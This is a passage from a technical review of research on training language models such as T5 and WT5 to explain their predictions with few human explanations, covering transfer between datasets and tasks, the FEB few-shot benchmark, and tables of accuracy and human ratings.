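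The joint model's accuracy fell by more than three points because it lost the labels along with the explanations. Jang and Lukasiewicz argue that joint models cannot use examples without explanations. This is true of their own joint model, but WT5 can train on such examples because of its keyword, and its accuracy held up with far fewer explanations. The separate models keep their accuracy because the label model never sees an explanation. They also scored nearly two BLEU points higher than the joint model. Neither study directly compared the separate models with WT5's mixture.

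A third option is to explain first and fill in the missing explanations automatically. With 10% of the explanations, Jang and Lukasiewicz's explain-then-predict system labelled 83.87% of the test pairs correctly. They then used its explanation generator to write explanations for all the training examples and trained the classifier on those, which raised accuracy to 90.16%. This let the classifier learn from the labels of examples that had no human explanation, and also trained it on the kind of imperfect explanations it would receive at test time. When every example had a human explanation, no labels were missing and the same change added only 1.1 points, so most of the gain at 10% probably came from the extra labels.

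On CoS-E, Narang and colleagues found that accuracy and BLEU changed little as the number of explanations fell toward 100. This is weak evidence about how many explanations a model needs, because the human explanations in CoS-E are too poor for BLEU to measure quality. WT5-11B scored only 5.17 BLEU when trained with all the explanations, and explanations the researchers wrote themselves scored 0.51.

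Narang and colleagues also read some explanations from the model trained on 100 explanations and judged them similar in quality to those from the model trained on all of them. This is better evidence than BLEU, although they give no figures. But matching the fully trained model is a low standard, since crowdworkers accepted only 30% of its explanations. They accepted only 16% of those in the dataset, so the full set of about 10,000 may be too poor to teach a model much more than 100 do.

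### Why highlights needed more examples

Results were much worse for highlights. Narang and colleagues tested two datasets in which people had marked the relevant parts of the text. In Movie Reviews, the model decides whether a review is positive or negative. In MultiRC, it reads a passage, a question and a proposed answer, and decides whether the answer is correct.

WT5 does not mark words in the input. After the label, it writes out each supporting passage in turn, and the researchers then look for those passages in the input and ignore any that don't occur there. They scored the result with Token F1. If $P$ is the share of the model's highlighted tokens that people also highlighted, and $R$ is the share of the human-highlighted tokens that the model found, then

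$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Movie Reviews has only 1,600 training examples. WT5-11B's highlights were still reasonable with 1,000 explanations, but the score fell to nearly zero as the number of explanations dropped toward 100. On MultiRC, which has about 25,000 training examples, the results were reasonable with 10,000 explanations, but Token F1 was zero with fewer.

Narang and colleagues suggest that generating many passages may take more supervision than generating a single sentence. This is plausible, but a model that had merely learned less would still pick passages that sometimes overlap with the human highlights. A score of exactly zero fits better with a model that produces no usable passages at all, which suggests a problem with the output format. The measures also treat poor output differently, since an e-SNLI explanation can score some BLEU points by using common phrases, while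 a passage that doesn't match the input scores zero.

*FiD-Ex* (2020) describes a model that receives input with a marker on each sentence and outputs the markers of the supporting sentences instead of copying their text. With T5-Base and 2,000 MultiRC training examples, this model reached a Token F1 of 65.9, close to the 67.2 that a version copying the text reached with the full training set. With the full set, the marker version reached 72.3.

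The model still had to identify just as many sentences, so the number of passages cannot by itself explain why WT5 scored zero. However, the comparison is imperfect because *FiD-Ex* did not test the copying version on 2,000 examples. It also kept the checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) with the best Token F1, whereas Narang and colleagues kept the one with the best label accuracy. A checkpoint chosen for label accuracy may come from a point in training when the model explains badly.

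WT5 also trained on many label-only examples that the marker model did not have, and these could have weakened the effect of the few explanations. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because WT5 still learned to produce explanations in the e-SNLI experiment, where they were far rarer.

The label-only examples were also useful because the marker model did not learn to classify reviews from a small training set. Trained on 400 reviews, a quarter of the Movie Reviews training set, it reached a Token F1 of 50.8 but labelled only 50% of reviews correctly, which is no better than guessing, compared with 97% when trained on the full set. It had learned to find the sentences that express an opinion, but not to tell whether the opinion was positive or negative.

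### Explanations from another dataset

When a dataset has no explanations, researchers can train a model on explanations from another dataset. They call this zero-shot transfer because the training data includes no explanations from the target dataset.

In 2018, Camburu and colleagues trained their predict-then-explain model on e-SNLI and ran it unchanged on two other NLI datasets, SICK-E and MultiNLI. SICK-E consists of short sentences, many of them from photo captions like those in SNLI. MultiNLI, often called MNLI, takes its sentences from many kinds of writing and speech.

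| Test set | Label accuracy | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| SICK-E | 53.54% | 30.64% |
| MultiNLI | 57.16% | 1.92% |

As before, the researchers graded the first 100 items by hand and counted only explanations of correct labels. The 1.92% probably represents one correct explanation out of 52, so the exact rate is uncertain, though clearly very low. Even the wrong explanations for SICK-E were generally on topic and true, whereas most of those for MultiNLI were nonsense or about something else.

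The two datasets were about equally hard to label, so label accuracy does not explain the difference. Vocabulary may explain some of it. The decoder could output only the roughly 12,000 words that appeared at least 15 times in e-SNLI. Those words suit descriptions of people in photographs, but MultiNLI includes sentences about military instructions and employment rights.

For the same transfer, Narang and colleagues instead trained WT5-11B on a mix of e-SNLI, which has explanations, and MNLI, which has only labels. At test time, they put "explain" before the MNLI inputs. The model labelled 91.5% of these inputs correctly, and crowdworkers accepted 82% of its explanations.

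In one example, the premise is that a man passed instructions to pilots who launched at 10:42 and afterward. The hypothesis is that the instructions were about how to engage. WT5-11B predicted "neutral" and explained, "The instructions could be about anything, not necessarily how to engage." The wording is formulaic, but the explanation identifies the detail missing from the premise.

In this training mix, every e-SNLI example had the keyword and no MNLI example did, so the model could have ignored the keyword and learned to explain any input that looked like a photo caption. The 82% shows that the model responded to the keyword even though it had never seen "explain" in front of an MNLI input.

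For a more distant transfer, from Movie Reviews to Amazon product reviews, Narang and colleagues included each movie review twice, once with an explanation and once without, so that only the keyword indicated which target the model should produce. WT5-11B then highlighted passages in almost all the Amazon reviews, about 2.2 per review, and labelled 98.1% of the reviews correctly. The researchers published examples but did not have people rate them. In one, a customer complains about a children's toy, and the highlighted passage is "the microphone completely stopped working".

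Human raters also judged a transfer from Movie Reviews to IMDb, a larger collection of film reviews. They accepted 94% of the highlights, the same share as on Movie Reviews itself, and label accuracy was 97.2%. This is the most successful transfer in the study and also the easiest, since both datasets contain film reviews. The rating method was also lenient, because raters saw one passage at a time and said whether it supported the label. Missing other important passages didn't lower the model's score, and a long negative review usually contains many phrases that raters would accept.

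### From 1.92% to 82%

The share of correct explanations on MNLI rose from 1.92% in 2018 to 82% in 2020. The two results differ in at least four ways: pretraining, model size, the use of MNLI labels in training, and grading.

*NILE* (Kumar and Talukdar, 2020) falls between the two. It used pretrained models much smaller than WT5-11B and trained them on e-SNLI without any MNLI labels. Three copies of GPT-2, each with about 345 million parameters, were fine-tuned to write explanations, one for entailment, one for contradiction and one for neutral. The simplest version of the system is predict-then-explain, as in the other two studies. A separate classifier predicts the label from the two sentences, and the system outputs the explanation written for that label.

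| | Camburu and colleagues | Kumar and Talukdar, simplest version | Narang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model pretraining | no | yes | yes |
| Size of explanation generator | small recurrent network | 345 million parameters per label | 11 billion parameters |
| MNLI labels in fine-tuning | no | no | yes |
| Graders | the researchers, with partial credit | three non-experts, averaged | five crowdworkers, majority vote |
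| Explanations counted | correct labels only | correct labels only | all predicted labels |
| Label accuracy on MNLI | 57.16% | 79.29% | 91.5% |
| Correct explanations on MNLI | 1.92% | 69.08% | 82% |

A model can therefore explain MNLI examples fairly well without MNLI labels or billions of parameters. In Kumar and Talukdar's other versions, the classifier reads the candidate explanations before it chooses a label, and between 71% and 75% of the explanations for correct labels were right.

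Kumar and Talukdar also rebuilt the 2018 explain-then-predict design from pretrained parts. Its label accuracy on MNLI was 56.11%, about the same as the 2018 predict-then-explain model's, yet 47.22% of its explanations for correct labels were right. The two models explain and predict in different orders, but the result suggests that pretraining can improve explanations of unfamiliar text even when label accuracy doesn't improve. This makes sense because a pretrained model can already write about instructions or employment rights, while the 2018 decoder had learned to write only from e-SNLI.

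Some of the rise also comes from grading. On SNLI, 64.27% of the explanations from the original explain-then-predict model with attention were correct, according to its developers. Kumar and Talukdar's annotators judged 92.47% of the rebuilt version's explanations correct. The newer model is better, but the grading standard also changed. When Kumar and Talukdar counted only explanations that every annotator accepted, the rebuilt version's score fell to 76.62%. On MNLI, the same rule lowered their simplest version's score from 69.08% to 50.72%.

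The crowdworkers who rated WT5 may have been lenient too. They accepted 78% of the human explanations in e-SNLI and 90% of WT5-11B's explanations for the same dataset. The 82% on MNLI is higher than the score for human explanations, although the sentence pairs are different. Each figure comes from about 100 examples, so the eight-point gap between the 82% on MNLI and WT5-11B's 90% on e-SNLI could be due to chance.

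Camburu and colleagues left out explanations of wrong labels, while Narang and colleagues asked whether each explanation supported the predicted label, right or wrong. This difference in the table matters less than it seems. If Narang and colleagues' sample had the same 91.5% label accuracy as the full set, between 80% and 90% of the explanations for correct labels were acceptable, depending on how many explanations of wrong labels the raters accepted.

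Lenient grading can't account for the whole rise. Even under the stricter rule, Kumar and Talukdar's simplest version scored 50.72%, and no reasonable grader would accept half of a set of explanations that are mostly nonsense or off topic. Pretraining is the most likely main cause. It is harder to judge how much model size and MNLI labels contributed, but together they can account for at most part of the 13 points between 69% and 82%, unless WT5's raters were stricter than Kumar and Talukdar's.

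Training WT5-11B on e-SNLI alone and testing it on MNLI would not fully separate those two causes either, because the model had probably been trained on MNLI labels before Narang and colleagues began their own training. They describe T5's pretraining as using unlabelled text, but *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced T5, says the final models also trained on a mixture of tasks, including MNLI, before fine-tuning. Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, excluded datasets in that mixture when they tested T5 on 19 unfamiliar ones. A clean test would need a model that had not been trained on MNLI labels, and the same people would have to grade all the explanations.

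### From one task to another

All these transfers stay within a single task, such as NLI or classifying reviews. Narang and colleagues also tried to transfer explaining from e-SNLI to CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions whose inputs and labels are quite different. Each CoS-E question has its own five answer choices, while e-SNLI uses the same three labels throughout.

The researchers trained WT5-11B on e-SNLI with explanations, e-SNLI without explanations, and CoS-E with answers only. This was not enough to make it explain its answers to CoS-E questions. They also had to make the two tasks look alike:

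- In CoS-E inputs, they replaced the task name "cos_e" with "nli" and the word "question:" with "premise:".
- In e-SNLI inputs, they listed "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction" as answer choices.

When they left out either change, the model did not learn to explain CoS-E answers. It seems to have learned to respond to "explain" only when the input looks like NLI, rather than as a general instruction. The model also produced explanations more reliably with beam search, which compares several possible outputs as it generates them, than when it took the most probable token at each step.

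With these changes, WT5-11B generated explanations for most of the CoS-E questions. Narang and colleagues published four, which they describe as cherry-picked. For a question about which rubber toy filled with helium will make a child happy, the model gave a fair justification for "balloon": "balloon is a toy filled with helium." For a question about where someone can get a bass fiddle, it answered "music store" and explained, "A bass fiddle is an instrument." This is true and relevant, but it leaves out that music stores sell instruments. Sentences of the form "an X is a Y" are common in e-SNLI, where they are often enough to explain an entailment. The model may have reused this form for questions that need a different kind of reason.

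If this is one of the four best examples, the typical explanation was probably worse. The researchers report no ratings or automatic scores for this transfer and claim only that it is possible. Later results support their caution: when Yordanov and colleagues trained the much smaller T5-Base in a similar way, human raters gave its explanations 8.3 out of 100 on WinoGrande and 23.9 on ComVE.

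## Transfer to a new task with a small number of explanations

Zero-shot transfer produced poor explanations, but a researcher who has thousands of labels can usually collect a few explanations too. Erliksson, Arpteg and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Domain Transfer of Generative Explanations using Text-to-Text Models*, tested how much a few explanations help. The model's explanations are highlights generated as text. It only copies out the sentences that support its label, as WT5 does on MultiRC.

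### From general English to scientific claims

The target dataset is SciFact, in which the model reads the abstract of a research paper and decides whether it supports or refutes a claim. It has only 546 training examples with highlights. Training has three steps:

1. Language pretraining. The researchers skip this step by starting from a public copy of T5, or of BART, a similar model.
2. Explanation pretraining. They fine-tune the model on a large dataset with human highlights, either MultiRC or FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia. Examples appear with or without their highlights at random, with the same "explain" keyword as in WT5.
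3. Fine-tuning on SciFact, with as many highlights as are available.

All three datasets become true-or-false questions, so the format stays the same from one step to the next.

The researchers scored the highlights with Token F1 and counted a copied sentence only if it matched the input exactly. In their example, people highlighted "I had a dog named Toodles" and one other sentence. The model copied the other sentence correctly but wrote "called" instead of "named" in the first, so it got credit for only one of the two and scored 66.7.

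| Model | Explanation pretraining | Token F1 of highlights | F1 of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | none | 64.6 | 78.5 |
| T5-Base | MultiRC | 68.2 | 81.9 |
| T5-Base | FEVER | 69.2 | 85.3 |
| T5-Large | none | 66.4 | 84.0 |
| T5-Large | MultiRC | 69.4 | 86.7 |
| T5-Large | FEVER | 69.0 | 88.4 |

These models trained on all 546 sets of highlights. Explanation pretraining raised Token F1 by up to 4.6 points for T5-Base and 3.0 for T5-Large, which the paper reports as relative gains of 7% and 5%. The gain for T5-Base is much larger than the variation between its five training runs. The gain for T5-Large is less certain because it comes from three runs that varied more.

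The predicted labels improved too, most of all after training on FEVER. This is unsurprising, since FEVER and SciFact both involve judging whether a text supports a claim, so FEVER provides training on the task itself as well as on explaining.

Erliksson and colleagues then kept between 0 and 500 of the SciFact highlights. With 200 highlights, T5-Large pretrained on explanations nearly matched the version that had all the highlights but no explanation pretraining. The researchers did not test 200 highlights without explanation pretraining, so it is unclear how much of this result is due to transfer.

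The quality of the highlights from Erliksson and colleagues' model collapsed as the number of SciFact highlights in its training data approached zero. Narang and colleagues' model had produced highlights for almost all Amazon reviews without training on any from that dataset, but it was far larger and kept training on movie reviews with explanations throughout. When Erliksson and colleagues used no SciFact highlights, the last stage of training contained only labels, and their model may have lost its ability to explain.

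Finding the right sentences also doesn't guarantee the right label. One claim was that stroke patients who had taken newer anticoagulants were less likely to die in hospital than those who had taken warfarin. T5-Large copied out sentences reporting this result but labelled the claim false.

### Fifty free-text explanations

Yordanov and colleagues used T5-Base to study transfer with even fewer free-text explanations. Their source task was NLI, with all the explanations in e-SNLI, and their target tasks were WinoGrande and ComVE, with only 50 explanations each. WinoGrande has about 39,000 labelled training examples and ComVE about 10,000. Other researchers have studied the harder case in which labels are scarce too.

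The researchers wrote 250 explanations for WinoGrande themselves to create small-e-WinoGrande, with 100 for training, 50 for validation and 100 for testing. In one item, geese nest in fields rather than forests because predators are very visible in one of the two, and the model must choose which. The explanation is that fields are more open, so predators are easier to see there.

The method needs more than the 50 explanations used for training. The researchers chose the learning rate and the number of passes over the data by checking how well each model predicted held-out human explanations, which for WinoGrande required another 50 explanations for validation.

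They compared four ways of combining the data (M1 to M4) with four baselines. In the table, "+" means the model trains on the datasets together, and "then" starts a new stage of training. "Labels" means the target task's labels, and "50" means its 50 explanations. The score is the human explanation score out of 100, counted only where the model's label was correct.

| Recipe | Training sequence | WinoGrande accuracy | WinoGrande score | ComVE accuracy | ComVE score |
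|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | e-SNLI + labels + 50 | 53.6% | 28.3 | 82.8% | 40.2 |
| M2 | e-SNLI + labels, then 50 | 56.0% | 44.1 | 80.6% | 40.6 |
| M3 | e-SNLI, then labels + 50 | 54.6% | 29.6 | 85.5% | 38.6 |
| M4 | e-SNLI, then labels, then 50 | 58.2% | 41.9 | 86.5% | 48.5 |
| Target only, together | labels + 50 | 57.2% | 35.9 | 83.1% | 27.7 |
| Target only, in stages | labels, then 50 | 59.7% | 34.7 | 87.8% | 31.4 |
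| WT5 | e-SNLI with and without explanations + labels | 58.0% | 8.3 | 76.2% | 23.9 |
| WT5 in stages | e-SNLI with and without explanations, then labels | 60.2% | 8.7 | 85.7% | 28.9 |

M3 adapts the procedure of Erliksson and colleagues. The two WT5 baselines are zero-shot, and annotators marked 71.1% and 60.8% of their WinoGrande explanations as not making sense. For a sentence about a red car and a blue car, WT5 gave the explanation "Red is a different color than blue."

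### What e-SNLI adds

The best recipe beats the best baseline on both tasks, but the recipes differ in more than one way. Measuring what e-SNLI contributes requires comparing each recipe with the same steps minus e-SNLI. For M1 and M3, that means training on the labels and the 50 explanations together. For M2 and M4, it means training on the labels and then on the explanations.

| Recipe | WinoGrande: score without e-SNLI | WinoGrande: with | ComVE: score without e-SNLI | ComVE: with |
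|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 35.9 | 28.3 | 27.7 | 40.2 |
| M2 | 34.7 | 44.1 | 31.4 | 40.6 |
| M3 | 35.9 | 29.6 | 27.7 | 38.6 |
| M4 | 34.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 48.5 |

On ComVE, e-SNLI helped in every recipe, by 9 to 17 points. On WinoGrande, it helped by 7 to 9 points when the 50 explanations had their own stage and hurt by 6 to 8 points otherwise. *Few-Shot Out-of-Domain Transfer of Natural Language Explanations*, an early abstract of this work, claims that few-shot transfer "far outperforms" training on the target task alone. This is true of M4 on ComVE, but M1 and M3 did worse than the target-only baselines on WinoGrande.

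ComVE may benefit more partly because it resembles NLI. Both tasks present two sentences, and many e-SNLI explanations of contradictions give a reason why something cannot be the case, as a ComVE explanation must. A WinoGrande explanation instead has to connect a cause with one of two candidates, and e-SNLI contains few examples of that.

Training on e-SNLI also slightly reduced label accuracy on the target task. Accuracy was lower with e-SNLI than without it in seven of the eight matched comparisons, by up to seven points. Erliksson and colleagues found the opposite, but their source and target tasks were much more similar to each other.

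### Why the explanations need their own stage

Yordanov and colleagues suggest that 50 explanations are too few to matter when mixed with much larger datasets. In M1 for WinoGrande, they make up about one training example in 12,000. Over three passes through the data, each explanation appeared three times among nearly 1.8 million examples. In the last stage of M2, the model trained on only the 50 explanations, for ten passes. With 16 examples per update, this took only about 40 updates, but all of them served to improve explanations for the target task.

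The imbalance between explanations and labels can't fully explain M3's low score, though. Without e-SNLI, mixing 50 explanations into 39,000 WinoGrande labels worked as well as training on the explanations in a separate stage (35.9 against 34.7). M3's second stage uses the same mixture, learning rate and number of passes, yet M3 scored only 29.6. The only difference is that M3 had trained on e-SNLI first.

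A plausible explanation is that M3 has already learned to write NLI explanations before the second stage. The WinoGrande explanations may be enough to teach a model that hasn't, but too few to change how M3 writes them. Consistent with this, annotators marked 43.7% of M3's explanations as not making sense, compared with 33.8% for the baseline without e-SNLI. Yordanov and colleagues mention another possibility, that M1 and M3 explain badly because they barely learned WinoGrande. These two models have the lowest accuracies in the table.

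The separate stage also brings the wording closer to what people write. On ComVE, perplexity on the human explanations in the test set (lower is better) was about 8 for M1 and M3 and about 5 for M2 and M4. Closer wording did not always mean better explanations, since M1 and M2 had almost the same human score there.

Dilution was less of a problem for Erliksson and colleagues, who mixed 200 sets of highlights into a training set of 546. Their method may therefore work well on small target datasets but badly on those with tens of thousands of labels.

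Yordanov's doctoral thesis, *Towards Human-Like Natural Language Understanding with Language Models* (2024), concludes that the best training method depends on the task, but that the best ones fine-tune separately on the few explanations. M4 is the safer choice for a new task because it was significantly better than every other method on ComVE and about two points behind M2 on WinoGrande, a difference that could easily be chance.

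### Correct and well explained

Multiplying the human scores by accuracy, as Kayser and colleagues do, accounts for wrong labels. On WinoGrande, this gives 24.7 for M2 and 24.4 for M4, compared with 20.7 for the better target-only baseline. On ComVE, M4 scores 42.0, compared with 27.6 for the better target-only baseline.

These figures include partial credit. If only a plain "yes" counts, the best recipes labelled an input correctly and explained it to an annotator's full satisfaction 14.5% of the time on WinoGrande (M2) and 31.7% of the time on ComVE (M4).

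The WinoGrande figure is low mostly because the models could hardly do the task. Each problem has two options, so guessing gives 50% accuracy, and M2 reached 56.0%. If a model solves some problems and guesses on the rest, an accuracy of 56% means that it solves 12% of them and gets another 44% right by chance. On this simple assumption, nearly four in five of the explanations that annotators rated were for lucky guesses. The model can still justify such an answer well, because it generates the explanation after the label. But the score then measures how well it can justify a correct answer it has already produced, which is easier than solving the problem.

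The same models labelled 81% to 85% of the validation problems correctly. The validation problems came from the WinoGrande training set, whereas the test problems had been filtered to make them harder. The models had apparently learned patterns that hold in the training set but not in the test set.

### Copying the sensible sentence

ComVE has a different weakness, in that the sensible sentence in each pair often indicates what is wrong with the other. Yordanov and colleagues therefore tested a baseline that copies the sensible sentence as the explanation. It scored 49.3, slightly above the 48.5 of M4, their best recipe.

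The copying baseline was given the correct label. In practice, it would need a classifier to predict the label, and the target-only baseline trained in stages labels 87.8% of the test items correctly. Combining that model's labels with copied sentences would score about 43.3 over all inputs without any learning from explanations, about as well as M4, the most successful transfer, which scores 42.0.

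The instructions told annotators that an explanation is not valid if it only repeats one of the statements, but they accepted many such explanations and marked only 2.9% of the copied sentences as too trivial. This may be because a copied sentence can sometimes be a reason. For example, "The fire will burn you if you touch it" explains what is wrong with saying that fire will cool you.

M4 did more than copy sentences. Annotators found that its explanations made no sense more often than the copied sentences did (18.8% against 5.2%) but were insufficient less often (28.2% against 36.8%). Some of the other correct explanations from these models just negate the nonsensical sentence, for example by saying that one cannot insert a thumb into a car's ignition switch.

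Most of the correct WinoGrande explanations were also trivial. In one problem, Logan ends a one-sided relationship with Robert, and the task is to decide which of them feels relieved. M4's explanation was that ending a one-sided relationship makes Logan feel relieved. Some were better, such as M2's explanation that chess is an intellectual game, given for a problem about who likes such games.

### How reliable the comparisons are

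The human scores come from 100 test items per task, minus those with wrong labels. This left 63 explanations for M2 on WinoGrande, each rated by three annotators. Based on the published replies, the standard error of this score is about 3 points if the three ratings of an explanation are independent, and about 5 if they always agree. M4's 17-point advantage on ComVE is convincing in either case, but the gains of 7 to 9 points on WinoGrande are convincing only if the ratings are close to independent.

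The annotators agreed with each other only slightly more than they would have by chance. For example, one WinoGrande problem concerns a corsage that is too small for a man's wrist. The explanation was that it would not fit if it was too small, and the three annotators replied "weak no", "yes" and "no". All three replies are defensible because the explanation is correct but contains very little information.

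The rating form also lowered scores. Annotators rated ten examples at a time and could rate no more than 80% of the model's explanations favourably, but had to rate at least 90% of the human explanations favourably. The researchers set these rules to make annotators more critical and to catch careless ones, but the rules make the scores not comparable with those from other studies.

The recipes are also sensitive to training settings. The chosen learning rate for M1 on WinoGrande was a tenth of that for M2 and M4. On ComVE, M2, M3 and M4 all did best at the highest rate the researchers tried, so an even higher rate might have worked better. Someone who copies a recipe without repeating the search for a learning rate may get different results. The published scores don't include a range over repeated training runs.

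Automatic measures would have led to the wrong conclusion. On ComVE, the target-only baseline trained in stages had a higher BLEU score than M4 (13.1 against 10.7), although its human score was 17 points lower. Human explanations in ComVE often resemble one of the two input sentences, so generated explanations that stay close to the input share many phrases with them. The two models had about the same BERTScore.

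### More explanations and a larger model

Yordanov and colleagues also varied the number of explanations, using M2 for WinoGrande and M4 for ComVE.

| Explanations from the target task | WinoGrande score (M2) | ComVE score (M4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.6 | 25.4 |
| 25 | 40.5 | 43.2 |
| 50 | 44.1 | 48.5 |
| 100 | 40.4 | 46.2 |
| 200 | not tested | 49.9 |

The first 25 explanations helped most by far, raising the score by 30 points on WinoGrande and 18 on ComVE. They would cost roughly $20 to $50 at the crowdworker prices estimated earlier. Beyond 25, the only statistically significant change was on ComVE, where going from 25 to 200 explanations added 6.7 points.

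This pattern suggests that the first few explanations mainly show the model what an explanation for the new task looks like. The model cannot learn much about geese, predators or refrigerators from so few examples, so that knowledge has to come from pretraining. If so, using a better pretrained model should help more than adding another hundred explanations.

The evidence that a larger model transfers better is mixed. Replacing T5-Base with T5-Large, which has about three and a half times as many parameters, raised the score from 44.1 to 49.5 on WinoGrande and lowered it from 48.5 to 45.8 on ComVE, but neither change was significant. T5-Large also labelled more of the 100 test items correctly, 68 instead of 63 on WinoGrande and 87 instead of 79 on ComVE. Multiplying the scores by these accuracies gives an increase from 27.8 to 33.7 on WinoGrande and from 38.3 to 39.8 on ComVE. Both models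 are small by current standards, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a much larger model would gain from 50 explanations.

### Sharing explanations between image tasks

Researchers who work on images have also tried to make explanations for one task useful for another. The most informative experiment is by Plüster, Ambsdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Harnessing the Power of Multi-task Pre-training*. They fine-tuned OFA, a pretrained model for images and text with about 470 million parameters, on three datasets:

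- VQA-X: questions about photographs
- e-SNLI-VE: NLI with a photograph as the premise, in a version that Kayser and colleagues filtered for *e-ViL* to remove explanations that no longer fit
- VCR: multiple-choice questions about scenes from films

They trained one model on each dataset separately and another on all three together. At least five annotators rated each explanation on the same 0-to-100 scale as before. The last column shows accuracy multiplied by rating.

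| Dataset | Training examples | Training | Accuracy | Rating | Accuracy × rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-X | 29,500 | separate | 91.2% | 89.5 | 81.6 |
| VQA-X | 29,500 | joint | 92.6% | 87.8 | 81.3 |
| e-SNLI-VE | 401,700 | separate | 80.9% | 85.7 | 69.3 |
| e-SNLI-VE | 401,700 | joint | 78.9% | 80.4 | 63.4 |
| VCR | 212,900 | separate | 71.2% | 68.9 | 49.1 |
| VCR | 212,900 | joint | 62.0% | 77.3 | 47.9 |

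Plüster and colleagues conclude from the VCR ratings that training on several tasks can improve explanations. The rating rose by 8.4 points, but accuracy fell by 9.2, and the product of the two fell slightly. The product also fell on the other two datasets.

Some of the rise in the VCR rating may come from a change in which questions count toward it. The joint model answered fewer questions correctly, and those were probably easier to explain. In the most extreme case, the separately trained model's worst explanations would all belong to questions that the joint model got wrong. Leaving those out could raise the separately trained model's average to about 79, so the true improvement is probably smaller than 8.4 points. When trained on VCR alone, a larger version of OFA with about 900 million parameters improved accuracy to 74.9% and the rating to 77.8.

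Joint training did not improve the explanations for VQA-X, although it is the smallest of the three datasets and should have had the most to gain from the others. There was little room for improvement, since the human explanations in VQA-X scored 89.9. The small rise in accuracy is mostly due to the models' different starting points. The separate model started from a copy of OFA that had been trained further on image captions, and a separate model that started from the same copy as the joint model reached 92.3%.

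In *Uni-NLX*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2023) trained one model on seven datasets, with about a million examples in total, and compared it with seven models trained on one dataset each. The smallest datasets again did not benefit consistently. BLEU rose from 25.6 to 26.5 on ACT-X, which has 18,000 examples about actions in photographs, but fell from 20.2 to 18.5 on A-OKVQA, which has 25,000 examples, and from 23.8 to 21.7 on VQA-X.

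They used only automatic measures, which are particularly unreliable for this purpose. In the experiment by Plüster and colleagues, BERTScore on VCR fell slightly while the human rating rose. In *e-ViL*, the correlation between BERTScore and human ratings was 0.43 on VQA-X but only 0.14 on VCR, where the same answer can be explained in many ways. The combined model's clearest advantage is practical, since it replaces seven models and uses a seventh of the parameters.

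Neither experiment tested what happens when one of the datasets has only a few dozen explanations. *S3C* (Suo, Sun and colleagues, 2023) addresses scarcity for questions about images, but it uses unexplained examples from the same task. Its model generates candidate explanations and is rewarded for how well they lead to the answer, so it can also learn from questions that have an answer but no human explanation. The model also trains on human explanations, which makes its text less likely to merely hint at the answer, as Latcinnik and Berant's word lists did.

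## Learning labels and explanations from a few dozen examples

Yordanov and colleagues had only 50 explanations for each target task, but thousands of labels. For a new task, a researcher may have only a few dozen examples of any kind. Marasović and colleagues studied this harder case and built a benchmark for it, the Few Explanations Benchmark (FEB). It combines four existing English datasets:

- e-SNLI, for natural language inference
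- ECQA, for commonsense questions, without the explanations of why wrong answers are wrong
- ComVE, for spotting the nonsensical sentence
- SBIC, for deciding whether a post is offensive

A model trains on 48 examples, each with a label and an explanation. The labels are balanced, so e-SNLI has 16 examples of each label, and ComVE and SBIC have 24 of each. The researchers chose 48 because models trained on that many examples in early tests did at least slightly better than chance on all four tasks.

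SBIC records which group a post targets and which stereotype it implies, and the researchers used fixed rules to turn these notes into sentences. For example, the group "women" and the stereotype "can't drive" become "This post is offensive because it implies that women can't drive." Every inoffensive post gets the explanation "This post does not imply anything offensive."

### Why the benchmark uses 60 splits

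With so few examples, results depend heavily on which ones are in the training set, and even on the random numbers used in training. *MEAL* (2022) reports differences of up to 23.5 points between few-shot runs that differed only in the random seed. Researchers commonly average over five random training sets, as *Entailment as Few-Shot Learner* (2021) does. Marasović and colleagues used 60 train-test splits, in line with the recommendations for few-shot evaluation in *FLEX* (2021). Each split has 48 random examples for training and 350 others for testing.

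A later study shows how much the splits differ. Solano, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *SPARSEFIT*, trained a model of about 740 million parameters on the same 60 splits. On ComVE its average accuracy was 80.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points, so a single split could easily have given 76% or 85%. Testing on only 350 examples accounts for a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.805 \times 0.195}{350}} \approx 2.1 \text{ points}$$

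Differences in training account for the remaining variation of about 4 points ($\sqrt{4.5^2 - 2.1^2}$). Averaging over 60 splits reduces the uncertainty to about $4.5/\sqrt{60} \approx 0.6$ points, which is small enough to compare methods.

The benchmark is also less realistic because Marasović and colleagues compared prompts on the same splits they report scores for, using thousands of labelled test examples. Someone with only 48 examples could not make that comparison and might choose a worse prompt.

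### Making a new task look familiar

The method is prompt-based fine-tuning. The researchers write each example in a format that resembles the model's pretraining data, then update the weights as usual. Because the model has less to learn about the format, it can learn more about the task from the 48 examples.

T5 was pretrained both to fill gaps in ordinary text and to do labelled tasks, including question answering, so there are several formats to imitate. Marasović and colleagues illustrate these formats with a ComVE item in which a stove was cleaned with a cleaner (sentence 1) or a mop (sentence 2). The human explanation is "A mop is too large to clean the stove."

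| Prompt type | Input text | Target text |
|---|---|---|
| Infilling | explain sensemaking choice1: *sentence 1* choice2: *sentence 2* It is (gap 1) that choice2 is less common because (gap 2) | gap 1: True; gap 2: *explanation* |
| Nearest pretraining task | explain sensemaking choice1: *sentence 1* choice2: *sentence 2* Less common is choice2 | True because *explanation* |
| Question answering | explain what is more nonsensical? choice1: *sentence 1* choice2: *sentence 2* | choice2 because *explanation* |

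The pretraining task closest to ComVE is COPA, in which a model picks the more likely cause or effect of an event, and the one closest to e-SNLI is MNLI.

The question-answering prompts were for UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained further on many question-answering datasets. The researchers also tried similar questions on T5 itself, using the question format T5 was trained on. The table gives label accuracy for the Base version of each model, which has about 200 million parameters.

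| Prompt and model | e-SNLI | ECQA | ComVE | SBIC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infilling, T5 | 75.1% | 27.6% | 49.0% | 64.7% | 54.1% |
| Nearest pretraining task, T5 | 79.2% | 38.3% | 55.9% | 65.1% | 59.6% |
| Question answering, T5 | 77.9% | 36.5% | 54.5% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Question answering, UnifiedQA | 75.0% | 41.4% | 67.3% | 67.5% | 62.8% |
| Guessing | 33.3% | 20.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 38.3% |

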